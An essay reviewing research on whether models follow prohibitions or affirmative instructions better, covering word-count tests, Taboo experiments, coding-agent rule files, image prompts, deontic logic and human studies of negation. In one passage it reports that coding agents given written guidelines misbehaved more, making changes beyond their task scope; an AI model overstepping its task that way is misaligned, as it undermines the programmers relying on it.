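In studies comparing affirmative and negative instructions, models usually do better with affirmative ones on short writing tasks. In a large test of coding agents, though, the only rules that clearly helped were prohibitions. None of these studies ran all four conditions of the comparison set out earlier, and most changed more than the wording, so they provide little evidence about whether mentioning the forbidden act hurt performance.

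### An early recommendation

*Principled Instructions Are All You Need for Questioning LLaMA-1/2, GPT-3.5/4* (Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen, 2023) lists 26 principles for writing prompts. The fourth is to use affirmative directives such as "do" and avoid negative language such as "don't".

The researchers tested each principle on 20 questions. For each question, people compared the model's answer to the original prompt with its answer to a prompt revised to follow the principle. With GPT-4, the revised prompts improved quality by 57.7% and accuracy by 36.4% on average. But those averages cover all the principles, including offering the model a tip and warning it that it will be penalised. Separate results for the fourth principle, on affirmative wording, appear only in charts, and with 20 questions, changing one verdict shifts a result by five percentage points.

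The comparison also doesn't fit the four conditions. Bsharat and colleagues describe their baseline only as the original, unmodified prompt, which might not have been a prohibition. To test the advice, they would have needed to word the same request once as a "do" and once as a "don't". Their list doesn't strictly follow the advice either, since another principle has users ask for an answer that "avoids relying on stereotypes".

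### One requirement in many wordings

The word-count experiments by Zhan and colleagues are a much fairer test, because only the sentence about length changed. In the main experiment, eleven models answered 100 questions three times under each wording, with a target of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The main analysis leaves out two Google models that gave very short answers whatever the instruction. The eleven models hit the target 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 39.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than N words".

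The other sentences tested complicate the apparent gain of about ten points from affirmative wording. The table gives the change in compliance, in percentage points, from the short affirmative instruction. The two affirmative rows come from the nine-model run described earlier.

| Wording | Affirmative? | Contains "exactly N words"? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | No | Yes | +0.7 |
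| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | Yes | Yes | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | No | No | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | No | No | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | No | No | −12.2 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | No | No | −15.2 |
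| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | Yes | No | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | No | No | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | No | No | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N | No | No | −30.5 |

The three wordings that keep the phrase "exactly N words" lost the least, although two of them are negative. Every wording without the phrase lost more, including one affirmative wording. This pattern was noticed afterwards in eleven sentences, so it could be a coincidence. If the pattern holds, a negative instruction does little harm as long as it also states the target plainly.

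Five people all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, but the models still did 12.2 points worse with it, so wording that people find ambiguous doesn't explain the losses.

The effect of the wording also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 55.0% with the affirmative wording to 29.7% with "do not", and Mistral Small from 24.7% to 7.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 82.3% to 78.3%, while GPT-5.5 did slightly better with "do not" (67.0% against 62.7%). In the nine-model run, replacing "Avoid using any number of words other than N" with the affirmative sentence that ends in the number would have cut Opus 4.8's compliance from 83.0% to 35.7%.

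This experiment lacks the no-instruction and combined conditions. It also tests priming poorly, because every wording mentions the same number and none mentions a wrong length that the model might then produce.

#### When models avoid a word they should use

A second test required the answer to contain a given keyword exactly once. Across seven models, compliance was 69.7% with the affirmative wording, 49.2% with "do not" and 38.7% with "avoid". Most failures were omissions, which rose from 22.8% of answers with the affirmative wording to 58.9% with "avoid", while repetitions fell from 7.5% to 2.5%.

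All the wordings named the keyword, so the test can't isolate the effect of mentioning it. But it does show that negative wording can fail for reasons other than priming. The models seem to have read an instruction about how often to use a word as a ban on the word. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70.3% with the affirmative wording to 12.3% with "do not". Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed (88.0% and 88.3%), so this effect also depends on the model.

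With a looser requirement, an answer of 8 to 12 words, the disadvantage of "do not" shrank to 3.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. When the answer had to be valid JSON, a strict data format, and nothing else, negative wording did better. Six models complied 13.1% of the time with the affirmative wording, 16.1% with "do not" and 20.6% with "avoid". Nearly all of that gain came from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7.0% to 55.0%, and both Claude models failed every time under all three wordings. This result is weak evidence for negative wording, but it rules out a general claim that "avoid" makes instructions harder to follow.

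### Principles for training and moral statements

Developers also choose between affirmative and negative wording when they write principles for training a model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares two answers according to a written principle, and its choices become training data. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama-3-8B, choose between answers in 1,800 conversations using 185 principles. The model's choices matched people's more closely with positively worded principles, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", than with negatively worded ones, such as "Choose the response that is least unreliable".

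The result reversed after training, when models trained on a constitution followed its negative principles well but struggled with its positive ones. The two findings involve different abilities, since one concerns judging two finished answers and the other concerns writing one. A prohibition may also be easier to satisfy, because an answer that never touches on private data complies with a ban on disclosing it, whereas any answer can fall short of being as reliable as possible. Kyrychenko and colleagues included no combined principles, and they studied principles used in training, so their work is only indirect evidence about prompts.

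Other studies test whether models agree with negated moral statements. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), openly available models disagreed with "They should NOT rob the store" 80% of the time, as though the "not" were missing. When the statement had no "not", they endorsed the proposed actions about as often as commercial models did. This supports the suspicion that some models overlook negation, but disagreeing with a sentence is different from disobeying an order. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a similar study, notes that its results measure expressed opinions, not compliance with prohibitions.

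### Leaving an object out of a picture

The strongest sign that naming something can backfire comes from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older image generator. In *Do not think about pink elephant!*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave it prompts that paired an abstract idea with an unrelated object to leave out, such as loneliness without a turtle, and checked the pictures by eye.

| Form of the prompt | Pictures without the forbidden object |
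|---|---|
| Draw [idea] without [object] | 24.5% |
| Draw [idea], which is [definition], without [object] | 34.9% |
| Draw [idea], include [another object] instead of [object] | 48.2% |

Naming a substitute doubled the success rate, even though the prompt still named the forbidden object. In the terms of the four-condition comparison, P − C is about 24 points. Part of that gain may come from giving the model more to draw, since adding a definition of the abstract idea gained ten points without offering a replacement for the object. The last prompt also changed "without" to "instead of", which may have contributed.

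Hwang and colleagues did not test an affirmative prompt or a prompt with no instruction about the object. Here both would be "draw loneliness". Because that prompt doesn't mention a turtle, it would presumably almost never produce one, and so would have worked better than every prompt they tried.

The result doesn't carry over easily to language models. Hwang and colleagues traced the problem to the part of the generator that turns the prompt into numbers. When a prompt named an idea "not" an object, those numbers were much closer to the idea plus the object than to the idea minus the object. Language models usually do take the "not" into account, since a prohibition tends to lower the forbidden word's probability. But putting a language model in front of the image generator didn't reliably help. When someone asked DALL-E 3 for love without a white bear, a language model expanded the request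 into a long description of hearts, sunsets and people holding hands but kept the ban on white bears, and the picture contained one.

### A banned adjective and a self-applied test

Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026) report in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* what happened when they tried to stop bad habits in a working product. The product drafts responses to tenders (formal invitations to bid for a contract), and it uses an openly available model that is not among the most capable.

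One rule told a model not to use a particular adjective. Over successive versions of the rule, the adjective appeared 11 times, then 18, then 29. Another note, headed "remove X across this bid", prominently named an unwanted term five times. The model responded with denials such as "without requiring an X-hosted environment", which raised a question the customer had never asked. A model could write that phrase while trying to obey, because it excludes X, but the reader of the bid still sees the name.

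By contrast, Yu and colleagues stopped the model from copying illustrative text word for word by putting the text inside a label that called it a shape to imitate and not text to copy. Verbatim copying fell at once from 13 cases to none and stayed there. The label is closer to a combined instruction than to an affirmative one, because it mentions the unwanted act and offers a substitute, though Yu and colleagues present it as an intervention that named no prohibition.

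#### How the test works

The system's most persistent fault was opening an answer by restating the requirement. Of 39 such sentences, 38 fell in the first 15% of their answers. Yu and colleagues dealt with this by giving the model a test to apply to its own first sentence:

1. Write the first sentence of the answer.
2. Delete everything in it that came from the requirement.
3. If nothing specific remains, write the sentence again.

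If a customer asks for a way to export data and the draft begins, "The agency requires a mechanism for exporting its data," deleting what came from the customer leaves nothing, so the model has to start again. "Administrators can download every record as a spreadsheet" passes because the administrators, the records and the spreadsheet did not come from the customer.

The test gives the model something to do and a way to tell whether it has succeeded, without listing forbidden phrases, and it applies to any wording of the fault. After Yu and colleagues introduced it, one common form of the bad opening fell from 35 in 144 answers to 2 in 44, and another fell from 37 in 144 to 0 in 44. On one tender, a judging model rated 27 of 40 answers as properly answering the question, up from 5 of 40.

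The fault didn't disappear, though. In a run with the same low counts of 2 and 0, the judge approved only 14 of 40 answers, because the restating had moved into forms that nobody was counting. Two of those forms accounted for 25 of the 26 faulty openings, so the final prompt also named and described them, with a worked example of each.

#### What the tender system can show

Yu and colleagues conclude that naming a construction concentrates the faults in it. Of the 26 surviving faults, 25 took two of the named forms, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The developers named those two forms because they had persisted, so we would expect most of the surviving faults to take them even if naming had no effect or helped a little. Testing the claim requires knowing how often each form occurred before and after the prompt named it, which the paper doesn't report. Its table also marks openings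 with "must" or "shall" as a named form, and none of the surviving faults took it. The worked examples may also have caused some of the faults, since a model can imitate an example of a mistake.

The adjective is harder to explain away, because its use rose while the rule was there. But the paper gives counts, not rates, and it is unclear whether the count of 11 came before the rule or under its first version. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they changed more than one thing at a time in several comparisons during development. The drafts may have grown longer, or the bid's subject may have called for the word more often. There was no affirmative instruction for the adjective, such as a preferred synonym, and no instruction that combined affirmative and negative wording.

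One of their experiments does change a single factor, and it tests prominence without any prohibition. They converted the model's notes on how to approach a bid from prose into nested, labelled fields, with the customer at the top. The number of answers that opened with the customer as the subject more than doubled, and the share of properly answered questions fell from 74% to 48%. With 31 answers per format, the result is suggestive. It fits the idea that whatever stands out in an instruction tends to appear in the first sentence of the answer, even if it isn't forbidden.

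### Substitutes that compete with a habit

Yu and colleagues cite Tang's *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* to support their view that a constraint's design matters more than its format. Tang's experiments are relevant here mainly because many of the constraints pair a prohibition with a substitute, and some of these still failed.

One constraint read, "Use CSS Modules for all styling. Do not use Tailwind CSS". CSS Modules keep the styling of a web page in a separate file, and Tailwind is a popular styling toolkit. The programs broke the constraint in 17 of 21 cases, typically because the model followed its habit of writing styles directly into the page's code, which the constraint didn't mention. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because another constraint required everything to be in one file, which conflicts with CSS Modules. In a different task, a plain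 ban on inline styles failed in 19 of 21 cases.

A later experiment tested eight more bans on a Claude Opus model, with nine programs for each. Several bans came with a substitute, such as printing messages instead of using Python's logging module. The model never broke seven of the bans, but it broke the eighth every time. That ban was on urllib, a standard Python library for working with web addresses and fetching pages. The instruction offered a raw socket, a lower-level tool, as the substitute. The model used the socket to fetch pages but still used urllib to parse the web address, which a socket cannot do.

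Tang suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because the second requires the model to suppress a solution it has already started towards. The experiments did not test this suggestion, since they compared short and long versions of each constraint rather than affirmative and negative ones.

### Coding rules that forbid and rules that direct

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence against the advice in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, a study of the files of standing rules that programmers write for coding agents. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports where a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

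One experiment ran an agent on 35 tasks with 18 written rules in place, and the agent succeeded on 65.7% of them. The experiment then removed one rule at a time. If success fell, the rule had been helping, and if it rose, the rule had been doing harm. Eleven rules made a difference of less than five percentage points. Among the other seven, all the rules that helped had one kind of wording, affirmative or negative, and all the rules that did harm had the other.

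| Rule | Wording | Contribution to success (points) | In tasks out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | Prohibition | +20.0 | +7 |
| Do not install new dependencies | Prohibition | +8.6 | +3 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | Prohibition | +5.7 | +2 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | Affirmative | −8.6 | −3 |
| Handle edge cases | Affirmative | −11.4 | −4 |
| Read existing test files | Affirmative | −14.3 | −5 |
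| Follow the existing code style | Affirmative | −14.3 | −5 |

Zhang and colleagues advise developers to write prohibitions and to be wary of affirmative directives, which is nearly the opposite of what the guides recommend.

This is weak evidence about priming. The rules are not matched pairs, since "Follow the existing code style" and "Do not refactor unrelated code" require different things. A fair comparison would have tested the first against something like "Do not depart from the existing code style". The researchers also measured whether the agent fixed the bug, not whether it obeyed the rule. If naming refactoring made the agent refactor slightly more often in harmless places, the success rate wouldn't show it.

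The numbers are also small. The ban on modifying unrelated files counts as helpful because of two tasks. Only the ban on refactoring made a statistically significant difference, and it would not remain significant after correcting for the 18 rules tested. The clean split between prohibitions and affirmative rules also depends on the threshold for counting a rule as helpful or harmful. With a threshold of three or five points, the chance of such a split by luck is about 3%. At ten points, only four rules remain, one prohibition and three affirmative, and the chance rises to 25%. Two other prohibitions, against changing the build settings and against adding unrequested documentation, fell slightly on the harmful side.

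Other experiments in the same paper don't favour prohibitions. When the researchers added each rule alone to 17 tasks that the agent normally solved, the ban on new dependencies was among the three worst rules. The agent failed four tasks with it, compared with about two expected by chance. In another experiment, which compared sets of ten rules, a set about working methods, such as running tests before saving changes, scored 63.8%, and a set of safety rules, which are mostly prohibitions, scored 60.3%. That difference was not significant either.

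#### The nearest thing to a pair

Two of the 18 rules have nearly the same meaning. One tells the agent to "make minimal, targeted changes", and the other forbids refactoring unrelated code or adding unnecessary features. The full set included both, which makes it a kind of combined instruction. Removing the affirmative rule lowered performance by 2.9 points, or one task, while removing the prohibition and keeping the affirmative rule lowered it by 20 points.

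This resembles C − A, the effect of keeping a prohibition next to a substitute, and here keeping the prohibition helped. "Minimal" leaves the agent to decide what counts as minimal, while "do not refactor unrelated code" rules out a specific change it may be tempted to make. The result is weak evidence against the assumption that an affirmative rule makes the matching prohibition redundant, because the difference was seven tasks in a single set of runs and other rules in the file overlap with both of these.

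### The cost of added affirmative directives

Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to the work that directives create. An instruction such as "Read existing test files" makes the agent read them on every task, whether or not the bug calls for it, and that reading competes with the repair. A prohibition requires no action until the agent is about to make the mistake. An affirmative rewording could therefore interfere with the repair more than the prohibition it replaces, even if it prevents the forbidden act just as well.

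Their other results give this explanation mixed support. Success didn't decline as they increased the number of rules from none to 50 (60.3% with none and 66.7% with 50), as it should have if every directive did some harm. Files of rules drawn at random from other people's projects helped as much as their own carefully chosen ones, with 63.8% for each against 50.0% without rules. The two figures without rules, 60.3% and 50.0%, come from the same 58 tasks, so their difference gives an idea of how much such results vary from run to run.

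*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) also found that coding agents given only written guidelines misbehaved more in several categories than agents given none. The paper's explanation is that the guidelines required fine-grained edits, but the agents had only crude tools, such as one that overwrites a whole file. Giving the agent a tool that could change a single function worked better. The comparison doesn't separate affirmative guidelines from prohibitions, so the increase in misbehavior may occur with any instruction that the agent lacks the means to carry out.

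Whether an affirmative instruction adds a step to the task probably matters more than the fact that it is affirmative. "Write in flowing paragraphs" adds no step, because the model has to format its answer somehow. "Handle edge cases" and "read existing test files" do add steps. Replacing "Do not refactor unrelated code" with "Review each change and confirm that it relates to the issue" would add a check to every task, whereas the original ban requires no extra work on most tasks.

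## What is lost when a prohibition is rewritten

Rewriting a prohibition as a positive instruction usually changes its meaning as well as its wording. Replacing "Do not use bullet points" with "Write in flowing paragraphs" rules out every other layout that the prohibition allowed. Whether this is a loss depends on what the writer wanted.

### What each wording permits

Let *A* be the set of acts open to the reader and *F* the forbidden ones. A prohibition permits everything in *A* that is not in *F*, written $A \setminus F$. An affirmative instruction calls for an act from some other set, *G*. The two instructions ask for the same thing only if

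$$G = A \setminus F.$$

If the rewritten instruction allows too few acts, it rules out harmless ones. If it allows some of the acts the prohibition ruled out, someone can follow it and still do what was forbidden. A single rewrite can have both faults.

Suppose a chatbot has seven layouts to choose from:

- flowing paragraphs
- a single sentence
- a numbered list
- a table
- lines that each open with a bold phrase
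- a bulleted list
- paragraphs with a bulleted list among them

Two of these contain bullets, so the prohibition permits the other five. The table compares it with some alternatives.

| Instruction | Layouts permitted | Harmless layouts ruled out | Layouts with bullets let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not use bullet points." | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "Write in flowing paragraphs," read strictly | 1 | 4 | 0 |
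| "Write in flowing paragraphs," read loosely | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| "Use a clear layout." | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| "Do not use bullet points. Write in flowing paragraphs." | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The instruction could mean that the answer must contain only paragraphs, or that it must be mostly paragraphs, which would allow a short bulleted list in the middle. The combined instruction rules out that list, but it still excludes the four harmless layouts.

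Rewriting "don't use bullet points" as "write in paragraphs" also rules out tables and numbered steps. That doesn't matter to a user who wants an essay, but a developer whose software displays bullet symbols as question marks has no objection to those other formats. If that developer tells the model to write in paragraphs, a ten-step recipe will come out as a block of text.

Counting violations would not reveal this loss. The four-condition comparison reports only the percentage of answers with bullets, and the recipe has no bullets, so it would not count as a violation.

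The developer could instead list the five permitted layouts, but this is equivalent to the prohibition only if the list of seven is complete. If someone asks for a computer program, the answer needs an eighth layout, a code block, which the list of five rules out even though the prohibition would have allowed it.

### Opposites

Logicians distinguish two kinds of opposite. *Contradictories* can't both be true and can't both be false, like "The door is open" and "The door is not open". *Contraries* can't both be true but can both be false. *Contradiction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) gives the example of a dog, which can't be both black and white but may be neither.

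Telling someone what to do instead can rule out options that the prohibition allowed. "Paint the wall white" rules out green, which "Don't paint the wall black" allows. Replacing "Don't use bullets" with "Write in paragraphs" likewise rules out tables. The meaning stays the same when there is only one alternative, as when "Don't leave the door open" becomes "Shut the door".

The same encyclopedia's entry on *Negation* (2015) adds that a statement can have several contraries, but its contradictories are all equivalent. "Do not use bullet points" therefore permits a definite set of responses, namely all those without bullet points. Anyone rewriting it as a positive instruction has to choose one of several contraries, which adds a demand that the prohibition didn't contain.

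Whether a pair of words covers every option depends on the situation. "Not red" means "green" if red and green are the only choices. *Modulating "Surprise" with Syntax* describes an experiment by Orenes and colleagues (2014), who tracked people's eyes as they listened to sentences such as "The figure is not red". Some people had heard that the figure could be red or green. Others had heard that it could be any of four colours. The negation had an inhibiting effect only when there was a single alternative.

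Some of the cleanest evidence for affirmative wording comes from experiments where the rewrite means exactly the same thing as the original. "Not left" means "right" when there are only two keys, and an answer with neither more nor fewer than ten words has exactly ten. Rewriting a ban on bullet points as an affirmative instruction rules out other layouts that the ban allowed, so a writer has to weigh any advantage of affirmative wording against the loss of those layouts.

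When a negation leaves many options, people don't seem to treat them all alike. *Activation levels of plausible alternatives in conversational negation* (Capuano, Sorg and Kaup, 2023) describes an earlier study in which people completed sentences such as "There is no dog here, but there is ___". In three of the four sentence types tested, they chose things more similar to the first noun than they did after an affirmative sentence.

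The 2023 study tested whether such alternatives come to mind without a prompt. In its first experiment, 240 people read German sentences such as "There is no apple" and then judged whether a string of letters was a word. Capuano and colleagues expected the negation to favour "pear", a plausible alternative, over "seed", which is related to apples but a poor replacement for one. The result was in that direction but just missed statistical significance. A further experiment indicated that the effect depends on how good the alternative is.

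If instructions work similarly, a reader told not to use bullets may switch to the closest alternative, perhaps a numbered list. If the user objected to lists in general, that is one of the worst choices the prohibition allows. Naming a substitute would steer the reader away from it.

Readers may also narrow a prohibition on their own. "I don't want to go" could describe someone who is indifferent, but people normally take it to mean "I want not to go". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a widespread tendency to hear a contradictory as a contrary. Similarly, a reader may take "Do not use bullet points" as a request for prose, which is the same change a rewrite would make.

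### Traits with no ready opposite

In *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004) studied how a trait's lack of an opposite affects how people understand and remember it. They chose 12 pairs of traits that most people in a pretest gave as opposites, such as warm and cold. They also chose 12 traits, such as "responsible" and "romantic", for which more than 80% of people thought of no opposite or just added "not".

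In the main experiment, 224 students read descriptions such as "Tom is not tidy" and judged whether a piece of behaviour fitted each one. When the trait had an opposite, they were faster to judge behaviour that fitted the description, such as Tom forgetting where he had left his keys. When it had none, they were faster to judge behaviour that fitted the negated trait. The analysis included only correct answers, so this happened even when the students had understood the "not".

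They then spent five minutes making words out of letters before taking a surprise memory test. The table shows how they recalled the negative descriptions.

| What they recalled | Trait with an opposite ("not warm") | Trait without one ("not responsible") |
|---|---|---|
| The negated trait, as written | 70% | 62% |
| The opposite ("cold") | 13% | 0% |
| The trait without the "not" | 14% | 38% |
| The negated opposite ("not cold") | 3% | 0% |

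Students kept the meaning of a negated description in 83% of cases when the trait had an opposite and 62% when it didn't. The traits without opposites were not harder to remember, because students recalled the affirmative descriptions about equally well (91% and 93%). Half of the students saw the negations marked by a red background instead of the word "not". The gap was wider among those who saw the word, who lost it in 45.3% of cases without an opposite and 9.7% with one.

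This suggests that both accounts of negation described earlier are partly right. People seem to fuse "not warm" into "cold" when they can, and otherwise store the trait with a "not" attached, which they can later forget.

The evidence has limits. When Mayo and colleagues sorted the traits from their first experiment in the same way, they found no significant difference, though only seven traits fitted either category. The students also spoke Hebrew, which lacks prefixes like the "ir-" in "irresponsible". English speakers may find a negation easier to remember when it is part of a single word.

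This finding comes from descriptions of people, but if it also applies to instructions, the prohibitions people are most likely to misremember may be the hardest to rewrite. Mayo and colleagues argue that many denials of a particular act, such as "I did not have sexual relations with that woman", have no affirmative form. "Do not reveal the password" has no obvious one either.

One suggestion is to replace a denial with a positive scenario that implies it. A defence lawyer, for example, might argue that the evidence is part of a conspiracy against the defendant instead of arguing only that it is invalid. But this claims much more, and if the police were merely careless, the conspiracy story is false even though the evidence is invalid. The added detail makes the new version easier to remember, but it also means the new version can be wrong when the original denial was right.

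The memory problem is also less serious when the instruction stays in view. A language model with "Do not reveal the password" in its prompt can use the "not" each time it generates a token, whereas an employee who read the rule last month has to rely on memory.

### Forbidden, obligatory and optional

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, treats a ban as a kind of duty. In the usual scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out,

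$$\text{forbidden}(p) = \text{obligatory}(\text{not } p).$$

"You are forbidden to use bullet points" and "You are obliged not to use bullet points" express the same rule, and neither gives an alternative. A writer can make a prohibition sound positive, as in "Make sure the answer is free of bullet points", while still mentioning the forbidden thing and offering no substitute.

An act is *optional* if there is no duty to do it or to avoid it. Under the prohibition, paragraphs and tables are both optional. Under "Write in flowing paragraphs", read strictly, paragraphs are obligatory and tables are forbidden, even though tables are not mentioned in either instruction.

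Standard deontic logic also has a rule that if doing *p* guarantees *q*, a duty to do *p* implies a duty to ensure *q*. An answer written only in paragraphs has no bullets, so an instruction to write only in paragraphs also prohibits bullets. The affirmative instruction is the stronger demand, because prohibiting bullets doesn't require the answer to be all paragraphs.

### Permitted lists and banned lists

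A writer who wants to rule out many acts can list either the banned acts or the permitted ones. The choice matters most for acts the writer didn't foresee, because a list of banned acts allows them and a list of permitted acts excludes them.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues for using prohibitions in training models. It says that faults are discrete, can be checked separately, and remain faults in any context. Each new prohibition narrows the range of permitted answers, and after enough of them, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

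The narrowing follows from the set notation, since adding acts to *F* can never enlarge $A \setminus F$. But the remaining answers will be acceptable only if the bans cover nearly everything bad. Yu and colleagues' tender system shows how hard that is, since requirements were restated in forms that nobody was counting. Whether a layout is a fault also depends on context, because bullets that spoil an essay suit a packing list. The paper's example of a format fault is an answer that doesn't follow the requested format, so someone must first have said what format to use.

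A permitted list is safer when the useful options are few and known in advance. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* applied this idea to coding agents with a selector that shows an agent only the tools relevant to its task, which keeps it from falling back on risky general-purpose ones. This makes *A* smaller, so nobody has to name a forbidden tool. The paper notes that restricting tools doesn't improve an agent's reasoning about how far its task extends, and its full system adds written guidelines for that. A selector that left out a necessary tool would also stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

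Some prohibitions already specify what is permitted. "Do not change files outside the project folder" permits exactly the same changes as "Change files only in the project folder", because "only" rules out changes anywhere else. Both define the forbidden files by reference to the permitted ones, so neither has to name a particular file the agent should leave alone.

*AgentGuard* (2026) keeps the ban but tries to narrow it. The system derives rules from records of coding agents' faulty runs. Each rule has up to five parts: when it applies, what not to do, any exceptions, what to do instead, and the stage of work at which to apply it. In that form, the rule about bullets might read: "When drafting a chat answer, do not use bullet points unless the user asks for a list. Instead, work the items into a sentence."

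The condition and the exception take harmless acts out of *F*. The substitute is meant to be the smallest change that avoids the bad outcome and still achieves the task, and here it applies only where bullets would otherwise appear. The rule therefore still allows a table, which "Write in flowing paragraphs" does not. *AgentGuard* also merges a specific rule into a general one only if the general rule restricts no additional legitimate behaviour. However, adding the condition, exception and substitute makes the rule longer, and it still mentions bullet points.

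### When instruction manuals say "don't"

Writers don't mention most of the acts they would object to, such as a chatbot answering in Morse code. Di Eugenio proposed in 1993 that writers say "don't" when they expect the reader to know there is a choice but be likely to choose wrongly. The example is a manual that says to dust-mop or vacuum a parquet floor, then adds, "Do not scrub or wet-mop the parquet." Writers say "take care not to" or "be careful not to" when the reader may overlook the choice.

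Vander Linden and Di Eugenio tested this in 1996 on about four megabytes of English instructions, mostly recipes and do-it-yourself manuals. They searched for phrases such as "don't" and "take care" and found 1,175 matches, or 2.5% of the expressions in the texts. After taking a sample and removing sentences that weren't negative commands, they had 239 examples, 167 with "don't" or "do not" and 72 with "take care not to" or a similar phrase.

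Each researcher then judged separately whether the reader would have meant to do the act and whether the reader would have known it was harmful. They agreed on both questions for 165 examples. The table shows their answers to the first question.

| Wording | Reader might do it deliberately | Reader might do it by accident or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't" or "do not" | 61 | 45 |
| "Take care not to" and similar | 0 | 59 |

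The instructions used "don't" for every act that a reader might have chosen deliberately. In 103 of the 106 examples with "don't", the researchers judged that the reader wouldn't know the act was harmful, and so would usually have had no reason to avoid it. The same was true of only 27 of the 59 examples with "take care not to". A cook, for example, already knows that burnt garlic is bad and only needs a reminder to be careful.

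The results partly support the hypothesis. Instructions about deliberate choices always used "don't", but 45 of the 106 uses of "don't" concerned accidents or oversights. The judgements about intention were also fairly subjective. The two researchers agreed on 76.1% of the examples, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The study compared two negative wordings, so it doesn't show when writers prefer a prohibition to an affirmative instruction.

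The parquet example shows why a manual might include both an instruction and a prohibition. "Dust-mop or vacuum" says what to do, but someone who vacuums the floor can still wet-mop it afterwards, perhaps to get it cleaner. So *G* and *F* overlap, and the prohibition removes the overlap.

Another of the manuals warns owners not to sand or tear up old vinyl floors that may contain asbestos, because doing so releases dangerous fibres. This prohibition is more exact than "Leave the floor alone", which would seem to forbid washing it, or "Treat the floor gently", which might allow light sanding.

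In a companion paper, *Learning Micro-Planning Rules for Preventative Expressions*, the same researchers added "never" and found that writers tended to use it when the reader's safety was at risk. The enlarged sample of 279 examples included 99 from do-it-yourself manuals and none from software instructions. The software texts were much shorter, but at the manuals' rate they would have supplied about 21 examples. One possible reason is that a program's menus already limit what the user can do.

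Coding agents have far more freedom than someone choosing from a menu, and programmers do write prohibitions for them. *ContextCov* (2026) quotes the instruction file for the code editor Visual Studio Code, which tells agents never to run `npm run compile` to compile TypeScript code. The command's name makes it an obvious choice, so this looks like a modern case of a reader who knows the options and is likely to pick the wrong one.

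*Harness-IF* (2026) offers a way to test the idea more widely. It labels 642 rules for AI agents by their logical form and by whether they follow or go against models' default behavior. About 60% of the rules are requirements. If programmers write prohibitions for the same reason as the people who wrote the manuals, the prohibitions should be concentrated among the rules that go against default behavior.

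Rana found that prohibitions helped mainly with words the model was already likely to use, which is also consistent with forbidding only what the reader is likely to do.

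## When the forbidden act must be recognised to be avoided

An affirmative instruction can fail when the reader would commit the forbidden act without knowing it was forbidden, because it leaves out the only information that could have prevented the act. Taboo, a party game built around lists of banned words, is an extreme case. Language models that didn't see the list avoided the banned words in at most a third of their answers, while models that did see it avoided them in 72% to 97%.

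### The game of Taboo

In Taboo, a player draws a card with a target word and five forbidden words, then describes the target so that other players can guess it. A card for "bee" might forbid "honey", "sting", "hive", "buzz" and "flower". These are the words most people would think of first, so a player who hasn't seen the list will probably use one.

In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) copied out 194 cards from an Italian version of the game and used them to test two small, openly available models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They ran the second model both with and without written reasoning before its answer. In one prompt, they asked for a description of the target in at most 30 words. In the other, they also listed the forbidden words and told the model not to use them or any word with the same root. They counted a description as compliant if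 it avoided all of these words and didn't contain the target itself.

| Model | Complied without the list | Complied with the list | Used a forbidden or related word without the list | Used one with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 64.4% | 7.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 70.1% | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 63.4% | 1.5% |

The last two columns correspond to N and P in the four-condition comparison, so the prohibition lowered violations by 45 to 62 points. Priming could have caused some of the remaining violations, on cards where the model would otherwise have avoided the forbidden words. The study doesn't report how many such cards there were.

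Time to think seems to help people too. When eight people described other cards, 82.1% of their off-the-cuff descriptions complied fully, compared with 97.5% of those they wrote with care. Most of their slips were words related to a forbidden word rather than the forbidden word itself.

#### What could replace the list?

An affirmative instruction would have to steer the model away from five particular words without naming them. "Describe a bee in an unusual way" might lead the model to avoid some of them, but it would have to guess which words to avoid. A list of permitted words would be exact, but it would include almost the whole Italian language. Rana's suggestion of banning a category, such as all cities, doesn't help either. The five words on the bee card share little except their connection with bees, and banning everything connected with bees would rule out every useful clue.

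The instruction "Describe a bee as a striped insect that pollinates orchards" would work, but its writer must have checked it against the card and would have to do the same for the other 193 cards. The writer still needs the list, even though the model no longer sees it.

Candussio and colleagues also tried leaving the list out of Gemma's prompt and changing the model's internal activity instead. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits this activity into features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. For each forbidden word, they found the feature that responded most strongly to it, then steered the model away from those features as it wrote.

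This raised compliance from 34.0% to 55.7%, far below the 91.2% reached by naming the words. Even that gain may be misleading, because about 45% of the descriptions written this way switched to another language in the sample that people read, and an English word will rarely break a ban on an Italian one.

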